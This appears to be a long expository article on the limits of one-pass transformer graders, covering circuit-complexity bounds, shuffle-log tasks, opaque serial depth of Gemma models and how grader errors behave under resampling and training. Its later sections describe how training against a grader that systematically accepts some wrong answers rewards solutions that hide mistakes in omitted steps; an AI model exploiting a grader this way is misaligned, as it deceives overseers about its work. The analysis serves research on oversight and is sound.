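This number has more than 10^34 digits. Deeper models have even higher thresholds. For the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B, Kurtulush calculates 10^(10^77.8) tokens. Even for a single layer as wide as the smaller model's layers, the formula gives 57,344^16, or about 10^76.

The theorem also requires L to be no more than roughly log log n, though its notation leaves out some factors in that condition. The proof fixes the size of every table, so it gives a more definite requirement. For the 28-layer model, the largest table has about K^(4.1 × 10^24) rows, where K is about 10^1,466. The whole prompt then has about 10^(10^27.8) tokens, which is far fewer than the headline formula requires but still far longer than any real prompt. If we keep the headline formula but let the precision p grow with log₂ n, as theorists commonly assume, the threshold rises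 to about 10^(10^35.3).

These numbers are so large because the proof works only if the tables are too large to copy to a single token. Chen and colleagues treat each layer as a round of messages between parts of the prompt and count the bits that can get through. In the 28-layer model, a token can receive up to 2 × 57,344 = 114,688 bits from each earlier table in one layer. A table with 1,000 rows and 10 bits per row has only 10,000 bits. On this count, the model could copy the whole table to a single token in one layer and look up the right row there.

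The proof also lets each token compute any function of the information it has received, but real layers are much weaker. The threshold is therefore the length at which this proof starts to apply, and models may fail at far shorter lengths for reasons the proof doesn't cover.

There is some evidence that language models make mistakes on these problems even when the inputs are too short for the proven bounds to apply. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proved an earlier bound for a single layer, which applies only if the tables have more rows than the layer has parameters, but it also gives examples of language models making mistakes on small problems of this kind. Kurtulush uses the bound of Chen and colleagues only as motivation, because it never applies at real lengths, but found that accuracy without written reasoning fell as problems required more steps.

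### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A recent result about logic puzzles shows that an asymptotic theorem can mean little in practice. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so as to meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A or B or not C". Trying every combination of values takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

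In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of it without human input. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's method takes about 2^E steps, where E is a constant times

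n × log log n / √(log n).

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, E would fall permanently below n at 65,536 variables. If the constant were 10, this would happen only at about 10^6,200 variables.

The actual thresholds are even higher. Voss (2026) reports in the news article *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that, according to Anthropic's own analysis, its method beats brute force only above 10^10,000 variables. Anthropic's abstract gives only the growth rate. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked through the parameter choices in OpenAI's paper and found that its best algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 (about 10^39,456) variables and clauses. The simpler algorithm in the main text does so below 2^(10^10) variables.

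The hypothesis is therefore false, but the new algorithms save no time on any formula that a computer could store. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) sees this as part of a longer history in which complexity theorists worked on the puzzles their definitions created and forgot the practical question of efficiency.

A proof that TC0 = NC1 could also make no difference in practice, because the constant-depth circuits for shuffle logs might have to be far larger than any model. We would need an experiment or a theorem with usable numerical bounds to find out what happens at a thousand shuffles.

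### A lower bound for 610 symbols

Some theorems give limits for specific input lengths. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer's *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic* (2002) concerns a formal language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. It proves that a circuit of two-input gates needs at least 10^125 gates to decide correctly whether each statement of up to 610 symbols is true. Such a circuit would not fit in the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton.

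The proof starts from the fact that there are far more Boolean functions than small circuits, so most functions need enormous circuits. Stockmeyer and Meyer showed that short statements in their language can describe one of these functions. A small circuit that decided every statement could then also compute that function, which is impossible.

This disproves the general claim that lower bounds matter only for absurdly long inputs, since 610 symbols is about the length of a paragraph. However, the language is unusually expressive, and few graders will have to judge statements in it. The bound is on circuit size, not depth. It applies to every computer and to graders that write out their reasoning, so it does not show a weakness specific to one-pass graders.

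Theorists have no comparable result for shallow threshold circuits. Chen and colleagues report that the best lower bounds for them have the form n^(1 + c^(−D)) wires, where D is the depth and c is a constant above 1. If c were 2 and D were 10, this would be about n^1.001. Simulating one attention layer takes at least about n² wires, so a transformer's circuit has far more wires than these bounds require. Proving much stronger bounds is a major open problem.

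### Steps that nobody knows how to combine

The pairing method works for the cups because two shuffles in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle. The combined effect of a thousand shuffles is still one of 120 rearrangements, so the description never gets longer. The method would also work for a deck of 52 cards, since a list of 52 positions describes the effect of any number of shuffles.

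Other calculations lack this property. Suppose each line of a worked calculation takes the previous result, squares it, adds the number printed on that line, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed 20-digit prime. After two lines, the result involves the fourth power of the starting number, after ten lines the 1,024th power, and after forty lines a power above a trillion. Nobody knows a short description of what forty lines do to an arbitrary starting number. If a solution gives only the starting number, the printed numbers and the final result, a grader apparently has to work through the lines one at a time.

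For a check like this, the required depth grows in proportion to the number of lines, not to its logarithm. If a model could complete one line per layer, it would need 80 layers for 80 lines. A real model might need several layers per line or fit several lines into one layer, but the growth would still be proportional. A few hundred lines is an ordinary length for a calculation that a grader is asked to check.

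P-complete problems, such as evaluating a circuit or testing a set of rules for consistency, are the general version of this difficulty. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that unless NC = P, transformers could not solve these problems at every input length, even if their depth grew like log n or a fixed power of log n. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of such depth can solve, and most theorists believe it is smaller than P.

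This belief is also asymptotic, and it concerns the hardest inputs. Many circuits and sets of rules are shallow, and a grader could handle them in a few layers. The cup game gave reason for optimism because twenty rounds are enough for a million shuffles, but that reason does not apply to deep circuits and sets of rules. For these, doubling the number of layers would only roughly double the length of the calculation a grader could check, whereas in the cup game four extra layers are enough to double it.

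### Opaque serial depth

To compare the depth of a check with the depth of an actual model, we need a more detailed measure of the model's depth than its number of layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose *opaque serial depth* in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest computation that a model can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret, such as a written token. For a one-pass grader, it covers all the computation between the input and the verdict.

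The definition uses circuits whose wires carry ordinary numbers instead of bits. A gate may combine two numbers, for instance by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one. It may also apply a smooth function, or one made of smooth pieces, to a single number. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates in a row between input and output. Numbers have to be added in pairs, so adding 4 numbers takes a depth of 2 and adding 4,096 takes 12. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function.

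Without a limit on size, the shallowest circuit might be a giant lookup table. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights. This condition is somewhat vague for a single network, since "polynomial" describes how circuit size grows as the number of weights increases. In practice, it excludes extremely large circuits.

They illustrate the count with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

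1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and replaces a negative result with zero (depth 1). This adds 2.
2. In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (depth 1), adds up the products (depth 2) and replaces a negative total with zero (depth 1). This adds 4.
3. The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (depth 1) and adds up the products (depth 2). This adds 3.

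The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although most people would call this a network of two or three layers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For the largest, Gemma 3 27B, the result is

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens. With 1,024 tokens the bound is 11,522, and with the maximum of 131,072 it is 11,662. The input becomes 128 times as long, but the bound rises by little more than 1 per cent. In the circuits of the simulation theorem, threshold gates remove even this small dependence on T.

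These figures are upper bounds on the serial work one pass could do. Each is the depth of a particular circuit, built by following the network's own operations, and a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Finding the shallowest one is probably infeasible. Much of the counted depth also comes from adding long lists of numbers, which does not advance a serial calculation by many steps. Training may also not have produced weights that use the available depth for the check in question.

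An upper bound can still rule out some calculations. If one line of the squaring calculation takes ten operations in a row (a rough guess) and no shortcut exists, one pass of Gemma 3 27B could complete at most 1,166 lines, whatever its weights were. A calculation of 2,000 lines would fit into its input at about 65 tokens per line, so a real model could reach its limit on a check of this kind even when the input fits. The true limit is probably much lower, because the model has to do each line with whole layers rather than individual additions and multiplications.

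The weak point in this argument is the depth the task requires. Theorists can calculate a bound on the depth of a particular model, but they cannot prove that a check of a given length needs more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning under uncertainty as a problem that low-depth circuits cannot solve if widely held conjectures are true. That result is also asymptotic, so it does not establish how long a plan has to be before a depth of 11,662 is too small.

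In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool to calculate bounds for newer models. The tool's bounds are looser than hand-calculated ones, so small differences between the two families mean little.

| Model | Tokens | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | maximum | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | maximum | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | maximum | 8,754 |
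| Gemma 3 27B | maximum | 11,662 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 256,000 | 8,978 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 256,000 | 10,886 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 256,000 | 21,235 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 256,000 | 13,750 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 256,000 | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 256,000 | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma has two entries because it starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 passes, rather than writing one token at a time. Each pass gives the next one a draft of the text and vectors that people cannot read directly. If those vectors count as opaque, all 48 passes form one long hidden computation, with a bound 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model it is based on. In practice, DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 passes, which reduces the bound to about a third of its 48-pass value.

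Engels and colleagues also replaced the vectors with a few likely tokens at each position and found no loss of performance on their benchmarks. If we count those tokens as readable, the longest hidden stretch is a single pass, and the bound is 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

For a grader, however, total serial work matters whether or not people can read the intermediate states. Asymptotically, 48 passes are no better than one, but at a fixed input length they allow much more serial work. With the same guess of ten operations per line, the bound for 48 passes would allow about 60,000 lines of the squaring calculation, compared with about 2,100 for one pass of Gemma 4 26B A4B.

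## Whether accuracy on typical inputs escapes the limit

If a shuffle log is long enough for the lower bound to apply, a one-pass grader must err on some log of that length. Sceptics reply that the grader may never be given such a log. The lower bound is a *worst-case* result, which concerns the hardest input of each length, whereas an error rate is an *average-case* quantity, the share of errors on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For many problems, typical inputs are much easier than the hardest ones, but in the cup game they are nearly as hard.

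### A circuit that is almost always right

He and colleagues give a simple example in which a circuit fails the worst-case test and still makes almost no errors. It uses A5, the 60 shuffles of five cups that an even number of swaps can produce. Suppose that nearly every log has at most three lines that move any cups, and that the other lines leave the row alone. A shallow circuit can then find the final order as follows:

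1. A lookup at each line marks whether the line moves any cups.
2. Threshold gates count the marks up to each line, which shows which marked line is the first, which the second and which the third.
3. The circuit copies out those three shuffles and looks up their combined effect in a table with 60³ = 216,000 entries.

The circuit is right on every log with at most three active lines. If the other logs have a total probability of at most 2^(−n), it errs on at most about one log in a million when n = 20, and one in 10^30 when n = 100. Logs with many active lines still exist, so under the usual conjecture no shallow circuit is right about all of them. The same construction works for any fixed number of active lines.

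A list of an AI agent's commands might resemble these logs. If most commands only read files and at most a few change them, a one-pass grader could pick out the changes and ignore the rest, however long the list is.

### Hard problems that are easy in practice

Software engineers have long dealt with problems that are hard only in the worst case. One is type inference in ML, a family of programming languages that includes OCaml. Before running a program, an ML compiler works out the type of every expression, such as "whole number" or "pair of strings", and rejects the program if the types do not fit together. Mairson (1990), in *Deciding ML Typability is Complete for Deterministic Exponential Time*, proved that no method can do this in polynomial time for all programs, contrary to what programmers had believed. He showed that every problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into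 a question about whether some ML program has consistent types.

A six-line program can produce an enormous type. Let f0 be a function that returns two copies of its input as a pair. Let f1 apply f0 twice, let f2 apply f1 twice, and so on. The type of f0's output mentions the input's type 2 times, that of f1 mentions it 4 times, that of f2 mentions it 16 times, and that of f5 mentions it 2^32 times, or about 4.3 billion. The course text *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) explains why compilers still work in practice. The work they do is exponential in how deeply such definitions are nested, and deep nesting doesn't seem to appear in real programs.

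Another example is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, of which 3-SAT is a special case. Every known method takes more than polynomial time on some formulas. But Vanhove (2024) notes in *SAT solving using conflict-driven clause learning and its application to classical planning* that formulas from industry tend to have structure that makes them solvable. The standard method guesses the value of one variable and works out which other values this forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a condition that rules out that combination. One contradiction can therefore eliminate a huge number of assignments.

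Fortnow observes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that people used to give up on a problem once it was proved NP-complete, whereas now they try other approaches. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis improved the worst-case theory of 3-SAT but did not change this. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the standard solvers. He also points out in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true even if SAT solvers and neural networks work well on all the problems people care about.

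These examples support the sceptics, but a one-pass grader, unlike a compiler or a SAT solver, gives no sign that an input is hard. A SAT solver runs longer on a hard formula, and its user notices the delay. A one-pass grader uses the same number of layers on every input and always returns a verdict, so a hard input leads to an error that nobody sees.

*Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) defines a standard for methods that only need to work on typical inputs. For every error share δ, the method must be right on more than 1 − δ of random inputs, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Any method with a low average running time can meet this standard with a time limit. If a program is always right and takes one second on average, at most 1 per cent of inputs can take 100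 seconds or more. Stopping at 100 seconds and guessing therefore gives a wrong answer at most 1 per cent of the time.

Davidovich and Ringel's experiments show that random inputs do not guarantee success for transformers. They trained models on small instances and then fine-tuned them on larger ones, using extra data that grew only logarithmically with instance size. The models stayed accurate on sorting and string matching, but several, including some very deep ones, did not stay accurate on finding the shortest path between two points in a network and on parsing sentences from a formal grammar. The result for shortest paths is about what training finds, because the paper's theoretical limits permit success on that task. The choice of distribution also matters. They chose random networks near the point where large connected clusters first form, and a different choice could have made the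 task easier.

### Turning any log into a random one

Fortnow asks what people could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do by other means. Codes are an exception because a useful cipher must be hard to break on nearly every input, not only in the worst case. Shuffling is also hard on nearly every input for shallow circuits.

The reason is that anyone can disguise a log as a random one and still recover its answer. Let g₁, g₂, …, gₙ be any log of shuffles from A5. Pick n random shuffles r₁, r₂, …, rₙ from the same 60, and write r⁻¹ for the shuffle that undoes r. Then replace the log with

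g₁r₁, r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, r₂⁻¹g₃r₃, …, rₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙrₙ.

Each entry is the single shuffle you get by performing the two or three shuffles written there from left to right. Each random shuffle except the last is undone at the start of the next entry, so the new log has the combined effect g₁g₂…gₙrₙ. Undoing rₙ gives the answer for the original log.

The new log is also completely random. Only one r₁ turns g₁ into the first line of a given target log. Once r₁ is fixed, only one r₂ gives the second line, and so on. Each possible log therefore comes from exactly one choice of the random shuffles, and since all 60^n choices are equally likely, so are all 60^n logs. A thousand lines that all leave the row unchanged become a thousand random shuffles, and so does the hardest possible log of that length.

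Suppose a circuit finds the right final order on two-thirds of random logs of length n. To use it on any particular log, we disguise the log k times, run a copy of the circuit on each disguised version in parallel, undo the last random shuffle in each result and take a majority vote. Each copy receives an independent random log, so each is right with probability 2/3, independently of the others. By a standard bound, the vote is wrong with probability at most e^(−k/18).

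With k = 74n copies, that probability is below 1/60^n. There are 60^n logs of length n, so the expected number on which the vote fails is less than one. So at least one choice of the random shuffles gives no failures. A circuit with that choice built in is right about every log of length n.

This adds little depth. The disguises need only lookups, which can all happen at once, and the vote adds a few levels of gates. For a thousand shuffles, the new circuit has about 74,000 copies of the old one side by side. So if a shallow circuit family were right on two-thirds of random logs at every length, another shallow family would be right on all logs, and TC0 would contain NC1.

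The conclusion also holds at each length separately. If no circuit of a certain depth and size is right about every log of 1,000 shuffles, then a circuit a few levels shallower and somewhat more than 74,000 times smaller cannot be right about two-thirds of them. So once a shallow circuit must make errors on shuffle logs, those errors are common. The argument doesn't show that shallow circuits must make errors at 1,000 shuffles, and the constructions for 80-layer transformers suggest that errors may not be unavoidable until the logs are far longer.

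### No better than guessing

A majority vote needs a circuit that is right more than half the time. A circuit that is right on 10 per cent of random logs does much better than guessing among 60 orders, but the vote would fail if it gave one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Miles and Viola proved in *Shielding circuits with groups* (2014; conference version 2013) that even a tiny advantage over guessing is enough.

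They wanted to protect cryptographic hardware against attackers who measure something simple about its wires, such as how many of them carry a 1. Their method represents each secret bit by a random log of shuffles. Together, the shuffles leave the row unchanged if the bit is 0 and apply a fixed rearrangement α if the bit is 1. An attacker who cannot distinguish the two kinds of log learns nothing about the bit.

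Their theorem for TC0 makes this precise. If TC0 ≠ NC1, then for every k there are infinitely many lengths t at which a bound holds for every shallow threshold circuit with at most t^k gates and at most k log t bits of output. For every α, the circuit's output distribution on a random log of t shuffles differs by at most t^(−k) from its output distribution on a random log of the same length whose combined effect is α. With t = 1,000 and k = 2, this would be one part in a million.

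The proof again disguises logs, but it leaves out the last random shuffle so that the combined effect stays the same. Suppose a shallow circuit accepts logs with effect α more often than logs that leave the row unchanged, by a margin of at least 1/t^k. To evaluate any formula in NC1, we use Barrington's theorem to write a log that has effect α if the formula is true and no effect if it is false. We then disguise the log many times, run the circuit on every copy and count how often it accepts. With enough copies, threshold gates can reliably distinguish the two acceptance rates. A shallow circuit would then evaluate every formula in NC1.

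This theorem assumes only that TC0 ≠ NC1, where TC0 may use a different circuit for each input length. It needs that version of the assumption because the argument builds suitable random choices into the circuit for each length. The theorem then holds for infinitely many lengths. The stronger assumption that He and colleagues make extends the result to all sufficiently large lengths.

Miles and Viola also proved results that depend on no conjecture, but for weaker circuits. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot distinguish the two kinds of log, even with on the order of (log t)² counting gates added. This result covers a one-pass grader with constant precision but not one with the usual precision, because the circuit that simulates the latter has far more counting gates. For constant-precision graders, He and colleagues cite the still simpler case of deciding whether a random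 string has an odd or even number of ones. As the string gets longer, the best possible accuracy falls towards 50 per cent, which is also proved without a conjecture.

For larger decks, the limit extends to deeper circuits. Miles's follow-up, *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC^1* (2013), considers shuffles of t cards in a log of t lines, so the deck grows with the log. It proves that even circuits of logarithmic depth (NC1) cannot distinguish the two kinds of log if NC1 differs from L, the class of problems solvable with very little working memory. Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs still takes only about log t rounds, but with a growing deck and two-input gates, each round takes about log t levels, which makes this method too deep for NC1.

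### The ceiling of a task

To compare tasks, He and colleagues define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit reaches on it. For a depth d and a size exponent s,

ceiling(d, s) = the highest probability of a right answer on a random input of length n, over all randomised threshold circuits with depth at most d and at most n^s gates.

A fixed number of forward passes is a shallow circuit, so no one-pass model can exceed the ceiling for its own depth and size. The paper then distinguishes three degrees of seriality:

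- A task is *inherently serial* if no shallow circuit family is right on every input. This is a worst-case condition and does not depend on the distribution.
- A task is *average-case serial* if some fixed share of inputs is out of reach. There is a constant ε above zero such that, for every d and s, the ceiling is at most 1 − ε once n is large enough.
- A task is *maximally serial* if the ceiling is essentially the accuracy of guessing. For every d, s and k, it exceeds the guessing rate by at most n^(−k) once n is large enough.

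Random logs of A5 shuffles are maximally serial. Suppose a circuit found the right order with probability 1/60 + δ. Then for some order α, its probability of outputting α would be at least δ higher on logs that lead to α than on random logs. Miles and Viola's theorem rules that out unless δ is tiny, so the circuit's accuracy can be at most slightly above 1/60.

With all 120 shuffles, known as S5, a random guess is right one time in 120, but a shallow circuit can be right one time in 60. Every shuffle is either even or odd, depending on the number of swaps needed to produce it, and the combined effect of a log is odd exactly when the log contains an odd number of odd shuffles. Threshold gates can count the odd shuffles, which eliminates half of the 120 orders and leaves 60 to guess from. He and colleagues prove that no shallow circuit does noticeably better, again under their assumption.

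Any feature of the answer that a shallow circuit can compute is a shortcut. If the feature narrows the answer to m candidates, a shallow circuit can reach an accuracy of at least 1/m. A5 has no such shortcut, which is why Miles and Viola used it instead of S5.

### From finding the order to judging a claim

A grader only has to accept or reject a claimed order, so guessing gives it 50 per cent when half the claims are right. Suppose the logs are random A5 shuffles and each wrong claim is a random wrong order. Let A be the share of right claims that the grader accepts and B the share of wrong claims that it accepts. Its accuracy is

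1/2 + (A − B)/2.

If we paired each log with a completely random claim, 1 claim in 60 would be right, and the grader would accept a share A/60 + 59B/60. For any fixed claim, a right pairing means a random log with that particular effect, and a random pairing means a random log. By Miles and Viola's theorem, the acceptance rates for the two can differ by at most some tiny ε. So A − (A/60 + 59B/60) ≤ ε, which rearranges to A − B ≤ (60/59)ε, and the accuracy is at most

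1/2 + (30/59)ε.

A one-pass grader at this limit accepts right and wrong claims at practically the same rate, so it can have a low false acceptance rate only by rejecting nearly every claim. A vote among many one-pass graders has the same limit because it is also a shallow circuit.

With all 120 shuffles, the grader can count the odd shuffles to find the parity of the final order. Of the 119 wrong orders, 60 have the wrong parity and 59 have the right one. A grader that rejects every claim with the wrong parity and accepts the rest never rejects a right claim, but it accepts 59/119, or 49.6 per cent, of wrong ones. On an even mix of right and wrong claims, its accuracy is 75.2 per cent. A shallow circuit cannot do noticeably better on long logs. To do so, it would have to distinguish orders of the same parity, and with the same disguise it could then distinguish A5 logs.

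| Task, with long logs | Ceiling for finding the answer | Ceiling for judging an even mix of claims | Degree of seriality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random numbers on a 60-minute clock | 1 | 100% | none |
| A5 shuffles, nearly always at most three active lines | close to 1 | close to 100% | inherently serial |
| Random S5 shuffles | 1/60 | 75.2% | average-case serial |
| Random A5 shuffles | 1/60 | 50% | maximally serial |

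These figures also depend on how the wrong claims arise. If every wrong claim in the S5 game came from skipping one line that swapped two cups, the claimed order would always have the wrong parity, and the parity check would catch every error. It would catch none if people skipped only even shuffles. The logs could be the same in both cases, so their difficulty alone does not determine a grader's accuracy.

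### Ordinary grading work

Nobody has established a ceiling for marking essays, checking proofs or reviewing code. According to He and colleagues, the ceilings for MATH-500 and AIME, two standard sets of mathematics problems, are unknown. They suggest a ceiling of 1 for tasks such as classification and request routing, which are intended for Jev, the one-pass model that Rao and Callison-Burch tested. The suggestion is plausible but unproven, and it rests on what people expect one pass can do.

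A ceiling is defined for a particular distribution, and nobody can write down the distribution of student essays or of proposed changes to a program. Proving a ceiling below 1 also requires an argument that covers all shallow circuits. For the cups, that argument depends on disguising a log as a random one and then recovering the original answer. Nobody knows how to turn an arbitrary proof into a random one whose correctness reveals whether the original was correct.

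Ordinary grading probably mixes items that need a long serial check with items that don't. Suppose that 5 per cent of items need such a check and have no shortcut, that a one-pass grader can judge the rest perfectly, and that half the claims of each kind are right. The grader's overall accuracy can then be at most 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5 per cent. The sceptics would be right that the limit hardly affects overall accuracy, but the grader would do no better than chance on the serial items.

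### When people keep only what passes

Average accuracy is a poor guide when the grader's verdict decides which answers people keep. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 10,000 times and 1 per cent of its answers are right. A grader that accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones will accept 95 right answers and 198 wrong ones. Its accuracy over all 10,000 answers is about 98 per cent, but only about 32 per cent of the answers it accepts are right.

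If θ is the share of all answers that are right, then

share of accepted answers that are right = θ × (1 − false rejection rate) / share passed.

With the same two error rates, the result depends heavily on how often the model is right to begin with:

| Right answers before grading | Right answers among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 84.1% |
| 1% | 32.4% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% |

This limits *resampling*, in which a system generates answers until the grader accepts one. In the 1 per cent case, the grader accepts an answer after about 34 attempts on average, and that answer is right 32 per cent of the time. Allowing more than 100 attempts helps little, since the system ends with a right answer 31 per cent of the time with a limit of 100 and 32 per cent with no limit. With a perfect grader, the figure would be 63 per cent with a limit of 100 and practically 100 per cent with a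 limit of 1,000.

Selecting claims with a one-pass grader does not help when the check is serial and has no shortcuts. If 1 per cent of claims are right before grading, and the grader accepts right and wrong claims at the same rate, then 1 per cent of the accepted claims are right. With the parity shortcut for S5, the share rises to only 2 per cent.

Selection also makes rare errors more common. Suppose that one in 10,000 wrong answers has a feature that always earns the highest possible score. A test on a few hundred typical answers would probably miss this. But a system that generates 10,000 wrong answers has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one with the feature, and if the system keeps the highest-scoring answer, it may well choose that one.

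Resampling k times makes such an encounter at most k times as likely. With an error share of one in 10^30, the circuit that handles three active lines would still have a negligible chance of meeting an error after a billion attempts. The sceptics' argument therefore still holds under resampling when errors are this rare.

### When a model trains on the verdicts

Training can do more harm than resampling because it changes which answers the model produces. For example, in a simplified version of reinforcement learning, the model generates answers in each round, the grader accepts some of them, and the model learns to produce answers in the same proportions as the accepted ones. At the start, 1 per cent of the model's answers are right, and the grader has the same error rates as before.

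The outcome of training depends on why the grader accepts 2 per cent of wrong answers. If its errors are random, so that every wrong answer has a 2 per cent chance of being accepted each time, training raises the share of right answers to 32 per cent after one round, 96 per cent after two and 99.9 per cent after three.

Now suppose instead that the grader always accepts one type of wrong answer, which makes up 2 per cent of wrong answers, and always rejects the rest. After one round, 32 per cent of the answers are again right, but all the wrong ones are now of the accepted type. The false acceptance rate has risen from 2 per cent to 100 per cent, although the grader has not changed. Because the grader now accepts every wrong answer but still rejects 5 per cent of right ones, the share of right answers falls to 31 per cent after two rounds and 23 per cent after ten.

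An error rate measured before training does not distinguish these two cases. Real training rewards systematic errors in the same way, though it changes a model more gradually and developers can add new checks along the way.

Circuit limits could produce such systematic errors. Suppose a one-pass grader catches every mistake in a written step but cannot check a long calculation that a solution leaves out, in which each step depends on the one before. Rejecting every solution with such a gap would also reject correct ones. But if the grader accepts solutions with these gaps, a wrong solution can pass by leaving out the calculation that contains the mistake. Training would then favour wrong solutions with gaps over wrong solutions that show every step.

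Systematic errors can also have causes unrelated to depth, such as short meaningless strings that some graders accept as answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, most false acceptances on the rule-finding puzzles occurred because the grader never tried the proposed rule on the case that mattered. Those errors are not evidence of a limit on serial work.

Researchers could separate the causes by filling in the missing steps of wrongly accepted solutions, carrying any mistake through to the end, and having the same grader judge them again. If depth was the problem, the grader should now be able to find the false step. If it still accepts the solutions, the cause is probably something else.

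## How much serial work trained models do in one pass

The theorems limit what a transformer could do in one pass with the best possible weights, but a trained model may do far less. To measure this, researchers have made models answer without writing anything first and counted how many steps, each depending on the last, they complete. General-purpose models usually fail after a handful of steps, on inputs far shorter than any theorem covers. Nearly all of these experiments test models on finding answers rather than grading them, so applying the results to graders is an inference.

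### Small transformers on shuffle logs

He and colleagues trained small transformers with two, four or eight layers from scratch on random shuffle logs, with one token per shuffle. The tasks were the A5 and S5 games and two controls with 60 possible answers each. One control adds numbers on a 60-minute clock. The other, called A4 × Z5, combines a four-cup game limited to the 12 even rearrangements with a five-position dial. Both controls have a ceiling of 1, so a shallow circuit can always get them right.

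One group of models learned to write down the order of the cups after every shuffle before answering. On A5 they reached an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced the written record with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 0.0167 expected from guessing. For models also trained with reinforcement learning on the final answer, accuracy fell from between 0.709 and 0.804 to between 0.014 and 0.019.

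These numbers match the theory but are weak evidence for it, because accuracy also fell to chance on the clock task, which a model can solve in one pass. The models had learned to read the answer from the record and had never been trained without one. Their accuracy after the record was erased therefore reflects what these models learned and doesn't establish what a model can do in one pass.

A second group of models provides a better test. They answered in a single pass and received the correct running result at every position during training.

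| Task | Ceiling | Guessing | Accuracy in one pass, 128 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute clock | 1 | 1/60 | about 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1 | 1/60 | about 1/4 |
| S5 | 1/60 | 1/120 | about 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |

Three of the four results equal the ceiling. The exception is A4 × Z5, where the models almost always worked out the dial position and narrowed the 12 cup orders to four, then guessed among the four. Everything they computed can be found by counting, ignoring the order of the shuffles. So in this experiment the models failed wherever order mattered, including on a task in TC0.

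The A5 models handled short logs. He and colleagues found that they gave the right running result at least 90 per cent of the time up to about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Applying 110 shuffles one at a time would mean fitting about 14 into each of the eight layers, so the model probably combined them in parallel, which takes only seven rounds if the shuffles are repeatedly combined in pairs. The eight-layer result is also better than the 31 shuffles that Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted formula gives for that depth, although they required 95 per cent accuracy and trained on longer logs.

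Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of shuffles a model could track. If that trend continued, a model with 64 layers would track about 5,500 shuffles, though three data points are weak evidence that it would continue.

### What the training signal does

The models did this well only because training gave them the right answer at every position. When the final order was the only target, accuracy stayed within 0.0012 of guessing on all four tasks and at every length, even on the clock task with only eight numbers to add. He and colleagues set these runs aside because a theorem can't be tested with models that learn nothing. The runs matter more for graders, because a one-pass grader that learns only from verdicts or preferences also gets no target for the intermediate steps.

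Trained models can also fail to learn shortcuts. A grader for S5 logs could reach 75.2 per cent by checking whether the claimed order has the right parity. But with 16 to 64 shuffles, a model trained only to report the parity of the final order stayed at 48 to 50 per cent, and much longer training did not help. When models were trained with targets at every position, most learned the parity, though at 64 shuffles only five of eight clearly did. A trained grader can therefore score well below even the low ceiling of 75.2 per cent that this shortcut allows.

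Another experiment varied how many of the intermediate orders four-layer models wrote down. Models that wrote every order were always right, but those that wrote every second order did no better than guessing. He and colleagues present this as evidence that a written chain must grow with the input. But a chain with every second order also grows with the input. Each step only has to combine two shuffles with the previous order, which four layers can easily do, so the failure must come from training.

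### The same game in words

He and colleagues also gave the A5 game to four of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object, listed the rotations to apply, and included a table of what each rotation does to each of the 60 possible orientations. The models could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

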